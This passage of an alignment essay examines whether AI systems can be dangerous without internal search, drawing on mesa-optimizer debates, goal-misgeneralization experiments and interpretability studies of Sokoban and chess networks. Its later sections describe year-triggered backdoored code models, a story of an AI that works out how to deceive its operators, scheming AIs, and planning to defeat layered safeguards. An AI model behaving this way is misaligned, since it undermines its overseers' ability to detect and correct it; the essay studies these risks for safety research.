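| Slime mold | No | Yes | Yes, for most observers | Mostly control | Yes, within limits |

The first two columns differ on the slime mold mainly because Hubinger and colleagues use the word "optimizer" differently from Flint. They could accept everything Flint would say about how a plasmodium recovers from damage, and Flint could accept that it stores no objective. No experiment could show that either usage is wrong. The same is true of the thermostat.

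Other differences in the table do predict behavior. A loosened bottle cap stays loose, a ball returns to the bottom of its bowl, and a plasmodium can rebuild a broken connection. A reader of Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. Undisturbed, it might look just like an ordinary cap. The difference would become obvious when someone tried to remove it, so disturbing a system is a practical way to test for such differences.

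Selection also lets a system reject an option without carrying it out. A chess engine can discard a losing move without playing it, but a plasmodium has to maintain a tube to find out how well the tube carries liquid. If a shortcut opens where there is no tube, a program with an up-to-date map can switch to it immediately. The flow model will never use the shortcut, and the living organism can use it only after growing into it.

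The flow model also takes much longer to settle on the shorter of two routes when their lengths are nearly equal than when one is twice as long. A program that already has both lengths can pick the shorter one equally quickly in either case.

An explicit objective also gives people something to edit. A programmer could turn all of a chess engine's skill toward losing by reversing the sign of its score. A plasmodium has no equivalent of that sign, so making it seek light instead of avoiding it would require changing how every patch of its body responds.

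## Can a system be dangerous without searching internally?

A slime mold that finds a short path is harmless, so it doesn't show that a system without search can be dangerous. The usual argument for that claim has two premises. A trained system can cause serious harm only if it competently pursues an unintended outcome when circumstances change, and it can behave this way without internal search. If both are true, a system can be dangerous without search.

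The first premise is too strong. An infusion pump that miscalculates doses can kill patients through incompetence, and a system with a badly chosen reward can do harm in the circumstances it was trained on. But this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because if harm has other causes, search is even less necessary for harm. The argument requires only that competently pursuing an unintended outcome can cause serious harm, which hardly anyone in this debate denies. The disagreement is about the second premise, mostly about how competent a system can become without search.

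### An agent that collects too many keys

Matthew Barnett challenged the 2019 definition within months of its publication, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He had earlier proposed a maze with keys and chests. An agent (here, a system that chooses actions) earns a reward for each chest it opens and needs a key for each one. If keys are scarce in training, going to the nearest key is a good way to earn rewards. In a new maze with many keys and few chests, an agent with this habit would keep collecting keys it can't use.

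A small network could behave like this without planning, by following a wall until a key came into view and then moving toward the key. The network's last step does pick the action with the highest output, but Barnett argued that the rest is a simple rule of thumb. The agent would still fail in the way that worried Hubinger and colleagues, by navigating well but pursuing the wrong thing.

Taking the highest output can be close to search. Vlad Mikulik, who wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger and others, discussed DQN, a training method in which a network predicts how much reward will follow each action and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Mikulik thought this might count as rudimentary optimization because the predictions represent the agent's objective. Other training methods adjust the choice of action directly and don't require these predictions. Two agents could therefore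 collect keys in exactly the same way even though only one meets the definition of an optimizer.

Barnett also doubted that humans, the best-known example of a mesa-optimizer given by Hubinger and colleagues, meet the definition. A person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so habits and hunches have already ruled out most of the options. Barnett saw little reason to think that the brain evaluates even those few alternatives against an explicit objective. If humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers, then a dangerous system need not be a mesa-optimizer.

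The researcher Wei Dai objected that the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans. Barnett answered that the argument was about typical human behavior, such as walking around, looking for food and working at a job. This answer concedes too much, because the human actions that most resemble the AI behavior people fear are unusual and carefully planned. The human example therefore gives little support to the claim that a system can be dangerous without search.

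Barnett suggested talking about "malign generalization", a term from Hjalmar Wijk, instead of mesa-optimizers. Malign generalization happens when people train a system for one purpose and it later causes an outcome so bad that they would have preferred the system to fail completely. This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the system.

### The lander that follows red ground

Dai had also asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer. Barnett offered one in January 2020, in *Malign generalization without internal search*. The agent lands a spacecraft on the moon. Two flags mark the real landing pad, but every pad in training is also red, and the agent learns to use the color. Barnett wrote out its behavior as three rules:

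- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right one at 45%.
- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

Suppose the real pad is blue and there is a red crater nearby. The lander steers smoothly into the crater. None of its three rules generates or scores options, yet its skill still works in the new situation and takes it to the wrong place. Barnett noted that the lander could be described either as mistaken about where the pad is or as wanting to reach red ground. The rules are the same under both descriptions. Better information about the terrain would not fix the problem, because the lander already locates red ground correctly.

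Barnett admitted that landing gently in the wrong place is not much of a catastrophe. The post therefore describes a hypothetical agent that has the same outer structure but is far more capable. This agent works out which of many situations it is in, then calls a subroutine for that situation. The subroutines can be as complicated as "prove this theorem" or "compute the fastest route to Paris".

One reader objected that computing the fastest route to Paris is search. Barnett agreed, but replied that the fault lies in the outer rules, which could send the agent to Paris at the wrong time even if a subroutine found the best route.

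The two posts therefore support different claims. The three-rule lander shows that misdirected competence is possible without search, but only at a low level of competence. The larger agent could be very capable, but it searches. It also shows that the wrong objective can lie outside the search. This matters in practice because a tool that extracted the route planner's objective would return "shortest travel time", which is accurate and harmless, but would miss the rule that decides when to travel.

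In the comments on the second post, Hubinger maintained that the framework still covers such an agent, describing it as an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch. Hubinger said that a fixed switch would be fairly easy to understand with good tools. Barnett asked what objective we should ascribe to someone who has agreed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent an objective that covers both cases, but it would be more natural to describe the rule. Hubinger was more concerned about an agent whose objective keeps changing as a result of its own optimization, which seems to happen in people and could be very hard to disentangle.

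### How much of the theory is necessary?

Simple examples like the lander exist, but Hubinger's main reply was that a system needs optimization to get capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. In a comment on the first post, Hubinger guessed that all the most worrying models search internally, at least to the extent that humans do, and called this one of the major open questions about inner alignment. Hubinger clearly stated uncertainty in both comments. Hubinger also saw an advantage if the guess was right, because researchers could then separate a model into a search process and an objective, and examine each one.

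The qualifier "at least to the extent that humans do" makes Hubinger's guess easier to defend and harder to test. When Mikulik later asked whether humans count as mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said that they probably do but are not central examples. A "bag of heuristics" (a collection of rules of thumb) probably doesn't count unless the rules guide some kind of planning. So a model that mostly follows habits and plans occasionally could confirm the guess and still have no clear objective for anyone to read.

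The 2019 paper combines the idea that trained agents are well described as optimizers with the idea that an agent's goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it. Mikulik proposed dropping the first idea and keeping the second, because the second explains why malign generalization could happen, which the term alone does not. If an agent competently pursues goals that differ from the reward, the results can be arbitrarily bad by the reward's standard, and people are not a counterexample, however their brains work.

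Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, set out three levels of worry in the same discussion. At the most general level, a model may generalize badly in any way. At the middle level, it generalizes badly and can reasonably be described as pursuing a goal other than the training objective. Shah based this on Dennett's intentional stance, so whether the description is reasonable depends on how well it predicts the model's behavior. At the most specific level, the model contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and objective.

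Shah worried about the middle level and thought the 2019 paper led most readers to worry about the most specific one. Shah preferred that people err toward worrying about too many cases, because a safety method designed for the most general level will also work for the other two. Mikulik agreed, and admitted to using "mesa-optimiser" for the middle level even though this was strictly a misuse of the term.

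Dropping the assumption of search makes failures harder to predict, though. As Mikulik pointed out elsewhere, if a system internally evaluates some quantity to make its decisions, we can predict that it will go wrong where that evaluation doesn't connect properly with the rest of the system. If we know only that a system looks as if it pursues the quantity, we don't know what produces the resemblance or when it will end, as with the red-seeking lander, which looks like a pad-seeking lander until somebody paints a crater red.

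Demski later sided with the broader view in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, which says the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. If weaker kinds of optimizer cause similar problems, preventing them requires stronger methods. Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* describes the core problem as the lack of any argument that rules out misaligned mesa-optimizers. On the broad definition, showing that a network contains no search would not be enough to rule them out.

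### Three prisoners

Another commenter on Barnett's first post thought the debate had overlooked how little planning it takes to be dangerous. For example, a prison architect might have to plan for three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing except escape. Carol reads, exercises and makes friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour gathering information and planning his escape.

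Bob resembles Carol as a person, but he poses a security risk like Alice's. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time, all five will fail together by chance only once in 100,000 times, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. Alice and Bob can both arrange for all five to fail at once, though Bob will need longer. The commenter concluded that we should ask whether explicit optimization for a bad goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behavior, not whether it explains all of it.

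Shah replied that the argument for risk holds under either definition, but that the choice of definition affects which solutions people try. Under the 2019 definition, the natural plan is to find the mesa-objective in the network's weights and check it. Shah doubted that this would work on a system like Bob.

The example is a good answer to Barnett's argument about people, since a mind that runs mostly on habit can still plan its most dangerous actions. It also favors Hubinger's side more than Barnett's, because Carol, the prisoner who doesn't plan, is the safe one. But Carol also has no particular interest in getting out. A fairer test would add a fourth prisoner who has memorized somebody else's complete escape plan. He would be as dangerous as Alice until the guards changed a lock, even though he never weighs one option against another. Training could produce a neural network like him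 if it rewarded the right sequence of actions often enough.

### What the experiments found

Barnett's agents were thought experiments, but researchers soon trained real ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles expertly but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this mistake much less common.

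They also built a version of the keys-and-chests maze. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the ratio was reversed in testing. As Barnett had predicted, the agents collected more keys than they could use.

This pattern, in which a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, is usually called goal misgeneralization. The boundary with ordinary failure is fuzzy, since one could also say that the CoinRun agent never learned to find coins. But that description leaves out how good the agent still was at everything else in the level, and it wouldn't help anyone predict that the agent would run to the right.

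Shah then led a DeepMind paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which defines the problem without requiring either reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, or the internal structure that Hubinger and colleagues had assumed. Its examples are quite varied:

- An agent had to collect apples while monsters attacked it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on short games, in which there were nearly always monsters left. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.
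- An agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even as it lost points.
- A language model saw worked examples in which it had to ask the user for two missing numbers before doing a sum. When a new sum had no missing numbers, it still asked an unnecessary question.

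These results are good evidence that competence can carry over to new situations when the intended goal does not. They are much weaker evidence for the argument's second premise, because the experiments recorded the agents' behavior without establishing whether the agents were searching internally. The worst harm in any of the experiments was a lost game or an annoying question.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, studies how to prevent this problem by changing the training objective. Suppose only 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from a convenient substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute and earns nothing in those levels loses only 1% of its average reward, so training on average reward does little to correct it. The alternative is to minimize the agent's largest regret in any level, where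 regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. The loss in that 1% of levels then counts in full. The paper proves that approximately maximizing average reward can still produce goal misgeneralization, while approximately minimizing the largest regret cannot. In grid mazes, existing regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization better than standard training, though not perfectly. This approach targets behavior, so it can be used without knowing whether the agent searches internally.

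### What does search add?

Barnett's lander has three rules, which cover three situations. If no red ground is in view, no rule applies. If a tall rock stands between the lander and the red ground, the lander flies into it. A program that searched through sequences of thrusts, using a model of how the craft moves, could find a way around a rock that wasn't included in training. If someone changed its objective to reaching blue ground, it could find a way there too. Search lets a system solve problems that its training didn't cover, which makes a bad objective more dangerous.

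One reader of Barnett's second post asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics work equally well. The reader withdrew the comment after realizing that Barnett's larger agent was allowed to search, but the question is still a good one for anyone who thinks heuristics alone are enough. It doesn't settle the matter for neural networks, which can learn from far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime and so may need to improvise less. Whether training produces search is a separate question, and *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* suggests that training may favor control instead.

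Systems without search can also get past safeguards, but mainly when each step brings some benefit. Drugs used against bacteria are comparable to the five layers of prison security. If one bacterium in a million resists any given drug and a patient carries a hundred million bacteria, about a hundred will survive the first drug. These multiply, and by the time a doctor tries a second drug, some of their descendants may resist it too. Given enough time, bacteria could defeat five drugs in a row without planning. But if the patient takes two drugs together from the start, only about one bacterium in a trillion can survive both, and resisting just one is no help. This is largely why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.

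A planner isn't limited in this way. Bob can spend a month befriending a guard, even though this gets him no closer to the gate, because he can foresee how the friendship will help later. The slime mold model has the bacteria's limitation in an extreme form, since it can never open a shortcut where there is no tube.

Another reason the slime mold is a limited guide to neural networks is that its rule solves only one family of problems, consisting of shortest paths and certain linear programs. A large neural network has billions of weights and may hold thousands of different rules, so it could do much more without search than any slime mold. But the rules it learns come with no guarantee like the theorem for the tube rule.

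Distributed systems can also fail in ways that aren't obvious from any single part. Another reader of Barnett's post gave the example of ants following each other's trails in a circle until they die. The colony normally finds food through this collective behavior, but under unlucky conditions it produces the circle. This is a malfunction rather than competent pursuit of a wrong goal, but it shows that a system without search isn't necessarily predictable.

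### Which dangers need search?

A system can be dangerous in several ways, and they don't all require the same mechanisms. A world model here means information the system holds, in any form, about what different actions would lead to.

| Danger | Needs a world model? | Needs explicit search? |
|---|---|---|
| Competent pursuit of the wrong outcome | No | No |
| Gathering a resource that training rewarded | No | No |
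| Gathering resources in a new way, as a means to something else | Yes | Probably |
| Behaving well until a learned signal appears | No | No |
| Working out a new way to deceive people | Yes, including a model of those people | Probably |

The lander alone justifies the first row. The agents that hoarded keys and shields support the second, because they had learned to value something that was once useful. Algae in a lake do this on a larger scale. They take up whatever nutrients they can reach, and when a large bloom dies and decays, it can use up the oxygen and kill the fish.

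Most arguments about power-seeking AI concern the third row. A system trying to finish a task in unfamiliar surroundings might acquire money, computers or influence because they would help with almost anything. To do this without earlier practice, it needs to know what those things make possible. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that future systems could learn internally represented goals that generalize beyond their training tasks, and pursue those goals by seeking power. This requires a represented goal, but it doesn't obviously require the search that the 2019 definition demands. A system that had seen enough examples of people acquiring resources might have learned to do so as the usual next step. Its behavior would be most reliable in situations similar to those examples.

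*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes the middle column of the table more precise with a mathematical result about agents that people can direct toward many different goals, some of which take several steps. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible on all goals up to a certain length, its choices alone are enough to estimate the probability that each action leads to each result, within a margin of error. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often.

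The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must pull it ten times, and first chooses one of two goals: that the door opens more than k times, or at most k times. When k is 6, a good agent picks "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of success. When k is 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. An observer can infer from this switch that the lever works roughly 70% of the time, and could repeat the process for every action to build a model of the agent's whole environment.

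The theorem suggests that a highly general agent probably has information about how its world works, but it doesn't show that the agent searches. A lookup table that covered every goal and every history would pass the same test, because the information would be spread across its entries. The theorem also doesn't apply to the lander, which has only one goal. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent whose goals take a single step need not have learned a model of its world. Their theorem assumes a finite, fully observable environment with fixed rules, which is simpler than the world most deployed systems face.

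### Deception with and without a plan

Deceptive behavior can follow a simple rule. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. A model like this could pass every test whose prompt gives the year as 2023 and still do real damage later, and following its rule takes no more planning than the lander needs to follow red ground. But people designed the rule and the signal, whereas a deceptively aligned model would have to work out for itself when to behave well.

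A system might deceive its operators without having any part that looks deceptive. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a story about this in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). Developers train an AI system to avoid deceptive thoughts, and it then meets a problem that deceiving its operators would help solve. Training has blocked the direct route, but the system also has general skills that the developers wanted, such as restating a problem in another form and solving it there. The restated problem contains nothing that resembles deception, but the solution the system translates back is to deceive the operators.

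Like the slime mold, the system in Soares's story has an important property that belongs to the whole, and an inspector who checked the parts separately would not find it. The story is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone could find deception by looking for a deceptive component. But it is not an example of strategic deception without search, because the system is a strong general problem-solver and solving the restated problem is likely to involve search.

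In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be aligned during training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from a general engine for achieving goals. In a messy system, goal-directed behavior comes from a tangle of heuristics with no such division. Humans seem to be messy, and they can plan deceptions, so a messy network might be as deceptive as a clean one without having a single objective that researchers could read. A messy system can still include search, as Bob does when he spends an hour a day planning.

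## What do neural networks trained on planning puzzles do inside?

Whether a messy network can plan is partly an empirical question, and researchers have answered it in unusual detail for one small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The network's plans spread across the board by mostly local rules, and in several ways they behave like a slime mold's tubes.

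A Sokoban level in these experiments has an 8 by 8 playing area with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time, and stepping into a box pushes it one square further. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The general version of the game is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the traveling salesman problem.

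Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, called DRC, in 2019. It has three layers, each with 32 grids of numbers called channels, which hold one number for each square of the board. To update a number, the layer combines the numbers at that square and its eight neighbors, using a small grid of weights called a kernel that is the same for every square. The three layers run three times before each move, and their activations carry over to the next move. An extra connection passes averages and maximum values from the whole board to every square, so the updates are not entirely local.

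The network learns from reward alone. It gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off, and gets 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step. It has no built-in model of the game's rules or program for looking ahead. Guez and colleagues found that it still played like a planner. For example, it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. A large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same behavior.

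### A plan laid out on the board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC network that solved 97.3% of new levels. It used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe took the 32 activations that a layer held there and predicted which way the next box to leave the square would go, or that no box would leave it. Another probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square.

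These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often very early in a level.

The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes for the move a given number of steps ahead had 64 times as many weights as the square-by-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes given just the board. The plan is therefore closer to a set of directions attached to squares than to a list of moves.

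A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. They added the pattern of activations that the probe associated with "the player never steps here" to the squares of the short path, and an arrow pointing onto the first square of the long path. The player then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random patterns of similar size had the same effect about 30% of the time.

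Similar edits to the route of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns succeeded only 4% of the time in the third layer, where the edits worked best. This is strong evidence that the arrows help determine what the network does.

Extra time improves the network's plan. In one set of levels, a box is next to a target at the entrance of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a quick point but blocks the corridor. With a corridor of 2 squares, the network solved at least half the levels without extra time. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three "thinking steps" to reach that rate, during which the researchers made the player stand still. The planned path grew backward from the far end of the corridor, and once it reached the entrance, the plan for the near box changed. In similar levels, Bush and colleagues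 could replace the extra time by adding the right arrow themselves.

The researchers describe the process as similar to parallel two-way search, because routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met. The network also dropped routes that couldn't work, such as one that required the player to stand somewhere out of reach. The evidence for this description is mostly pictures of plans in hand-built levels, so it is weaker than the evidence from the edits.

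The network can gain time to plan by moving the player in a circle. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that it often does this before a move it can't undo, and that its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels and could read the plan from many of them without probes. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means a box on that square will go right.

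The researchers counted 59 channels that they call path channels: 20 for the movement of boxes, 10 for the player's movement, and 29 that combine several directions. The other 37 channels include some for the player's next move, some for the positions of targets, and 21 that they couldn't interpret.

The researchers checked this classification by ablation, which means removing or zeroing part of a network to see what depends on it. They erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step but let it recompute its values from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. The size of the groups explains only part of this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

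They also measured how often editing a group of channels could make the network take a different, intended move:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move | about 99% |
| Channels for the movement of boxes | 86.3% |
| Channels for the player's movement | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using the 2024 study's probes | 82.5% |
| Player movement, using the 2024 study's probes | 20.7% |

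The player's channels score lower partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

Some kernels respond to boxes and targets on the board by activating path channels in nearby squares. These activations form the first fragments of a route between a box and a target, leading away from the box or toward the target. Extension kernels then lengthen the fragments one square at a time.

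Suppose a box is on square 1 of an empty row and a target is on square 6. The plan needs a "box right" arrow on each of squares 1 to 5. In an idealized version of the mechanism, the plan starts with arrows on squares 1 and 5. One round of extension adds arrows on squares 2 and 4, and in the next round both fragments reach square 3. Extending from the box alone would take four rounds.

Other kernels make a route turn by passing activation from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it.

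The extension kernels contain part of a transition model, a world model that covers the results of single moves. They place the next arrow where a push would move the box. The designers didn't supply this model, so it must have come from training.

Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the extension kernels spread these values back along the route just as they spread positive ones. In one level, a route growing back from a target passed a junction, went straight up, turned right and hit a wall. A negative value then traveled back along the route and weakened it at the junction, which allowed a different branch to grow and eventually reach the box.

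When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated the test on examples from 512 levels. In channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, the change stopped a route from fading in 85.1% of cases. In channels for earlier moves, it did so in only 48.9%, perhaps because negative values have other uses there.

One of these other uses is winner-take-all, a form of competition in which the strongest option suppresses the others. If "right" and "down" are both active at the same square, each reduces the other, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first and one disappeared within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions, both routes stayed active.

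The competition affects only the channels for moves in the near future. Channels for later moves can hold a different direction at the same square, which the network needs when two boxes cross that square at different times.

Four more networks with the same design, trained separately, also developed path channels and extension kernels. An automatic method found 28 to 38 planning channels in each of the five networks, and most showed the winner-take-all pattern clearly. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all five networks played the same game, and their shared design, which updates each square from its neighbors, is well suited to drawing routes on a grid.

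Bush and colleagues found early signs of something similar in a network with no memory between moves. Its plan became more accurate from layer to layer.

The explanation is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and moving the player one square can change the plan for no obvious reason.

### Why it usually takes the shorter route

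The network usually pushes a box along the shortest route. Routes grow by about one square per round, so a short route normally connects the box to the target first, and a winner-take-all mechanism then suppresses the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations of a path do not reflect its length, so the network does not appear to give shorter routes higher scores, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step.

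They tested this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network chose the 13-square route, apparently because its last stretch produced a stronger activation. When they left the 13-square route three squares short of the target and the 7-square route two squares short, the network chose the 7-square route.

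A network that scored routes by length should have chosen the 7-square route both times. The test used only one hand-built level and artificial starting activations, but the result is what we would expect from the mechanism. In ordinary levels, preferring short routes and preferring routes that connect early nearly always lead to the same choice.

Short routes are part of what Hubinger and colleagues call the network's behavioral objective, meaning the objective an observer would ascribe to it. A tool that searched the activations for a number representing each route's length would find none, and an observer who predicted that the network would choose the shorter route would be wrong whenever a longer one had enough of a head start.

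### How similar is this to a slime mold?

The Sokoban network and the slime mold model both build good routes through changes that depend mainly on local conditions. A junction's pressure in the slime mold model depends directly on its neighbors' pressures, and a square's activation in the network depends mostly on the activations next to it. Routes compete in both systems, because tubes share a fixed supply of liquid and the network's directions suppress each other through negative weights.

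The slime mold and the network also both eliminate dead ends without evaluating a whole route. A dead-end tube in the slime mold has no flow, so all of it withers at once, while the network has to rule out a dead-end path square by square, working back from the wall.

Neither system stores a preference for short routes as a value, but length affects them differently. In the tube rule, length affects a tube's flow for as long as the tube exists, so a short tube can overcome even a large head start by a longer one. In the network, length mainly affects how long a route takes to connect, so a long route that connects first can keep its lead.

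This makes the network more like the slime mold model with steeper growth, where a large enough lead also decides the winner. The network has learned a much broader skill than the simple tube rule, but unlike that rule, it isn't guaranteed to find the shortest path.

A related weakness is that the network can miss a shortcut that opens during a level. When Bush and colleagues blocked a planned route, the network found another in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the new route in three examples and ignored it in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones, which would fit the winner-take-all mechanism.

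The biggest difference between the network and a slime mold is that the network has a transition model. A slime mold has to test routes with its own body, but the network can build a route in its activations and abandon it before anything on the board moves. This is essential in Sokoban, where a bad push can make the level unsolvable.

Bush and colleagues also tested the network on levels with no player to move the boxes. It still planned routes from the boxes to the targets.

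The network's plans also account for more than path length. When two boxes could reach the same target and one of them couldn't reach any other target, the network sent the other box elsewhere. In the corridor levels, the useful path for one box depended on where the player would need to walk later. The tube rule doesn't represent conflicts of this kind.

The slime mold's tube rule works in a network of any size, but the Sokoban network's plans fade with distance. The Sokoban network was trained on small boards, and in one 40 by 40 level its routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve that level. Larger increases could trap the plan in a loop and make the other activations change chaotically.

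### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work shows conclusively that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist". They cite as evidence the network's internal planning and its learned value function, which measures how good its options are. They note that this function differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step.

A year earlier, in their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues had been more cautious, reporting with low confidence that the network did not search. They defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They found neither a value for each plan nor any sign that the network held several plans at once. The levels where extra thinking time helped most were also not the ones that required the most work from A*, a standard search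 algorithm.

The later study partly answers this objection by showing that two routes are active at the same time and that a mechanism selects between them. The network counts as a mesa-optimizer if it meets the three requirements of the 2019 definition.

The process is clearly internal, and there is a good case that it is search, because the network generates alternative routes and keeps some of them. The routes share squares and the network often drops them in fragments, so they don't form a neat list of candidates. But Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search even though it has only one candidate at a time, so the lack of a list shouldn't rule out calling this process search.

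The explicit objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q function, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring in a given situation. Targets create positive values, obstacles create negative ones, and both spread along routes until the stronger direction dominates. These values look like local scores, since each applies to a direction at one square rather than to a complete plan.

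The activations seem to measure how strongly a square belongs to a route that works. They are a poor measure of reward because they ignore route length, and biases in the weights can favor "down" over "right" when the routes are equally good.

The network does have a separate output that estimates future reward, and the training process uses this estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues think the output probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate depends on a plan that already exists and doesn't explain how the network chose that plan.

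If an activation that favors connected routes counts as an explicit objective, the network is a mesa-optimizer. If the objective must be able to score a whole plan and be separate from the process that builds it, nobody has found such an objective in this network. This stricter reading seems closer to what Hubinger and colleagues meant, because they hoped researchers could examine a model's search and its objective separately. The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer is therefore too strong, although this network is much closer to being one than a slime mold is.

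Some of the network's goals may also be more explicit than others. The kernels that start routes at targets are specific weights, and researchers could try to edit them to respond to another kind of square. If the network then pushed boxes to those squares just as skillfully, these weights would work much like a stored goal. The preference for short routes comes from the speed at which all the routes spread, so there is no obvious set of weights to edit for it.

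### A mouse that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had already tried this kind of editing on a network that guides a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network was one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and during its training the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. Going to the top right was therefore a good way to find the cheese, so the network could learn to seek the cheese, the top right, or a mixture of both.

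Mini and colleagues studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze and found that it pursued different goals in different situations. They identified eleven channels that track the position of the cheese, and by editing them they could partly control where the mouse went. Their control was partial because the network represented the goal in several places and also responded to other features of the maze.

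This supports the idea that a network can have an editable goal without having one formula that scores every option. It is weaker evidence about planning, since a network could represent where the cheese is without comparing routes to it.

### Look-ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network processes a position in a single pass through 15 layers and gives each legal move a probability. Unlike the Sokoban network, it learned from the results of explicit search, because its training data came from games that an earlier network played using the search program.

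Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, the researchers replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly different position. Doing this at the square where the third move would end had an unusually large effect, on average enough to reduce a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. They also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

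This showed that the network represents future moves and uses them, but not that it compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues say one might call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weak traces of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, and evidence that the network considers more than one line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the alternative. Both lines therefore affect the choice, but this doesn't show whether the network scores each one.

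The network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out, for each layer, which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker.

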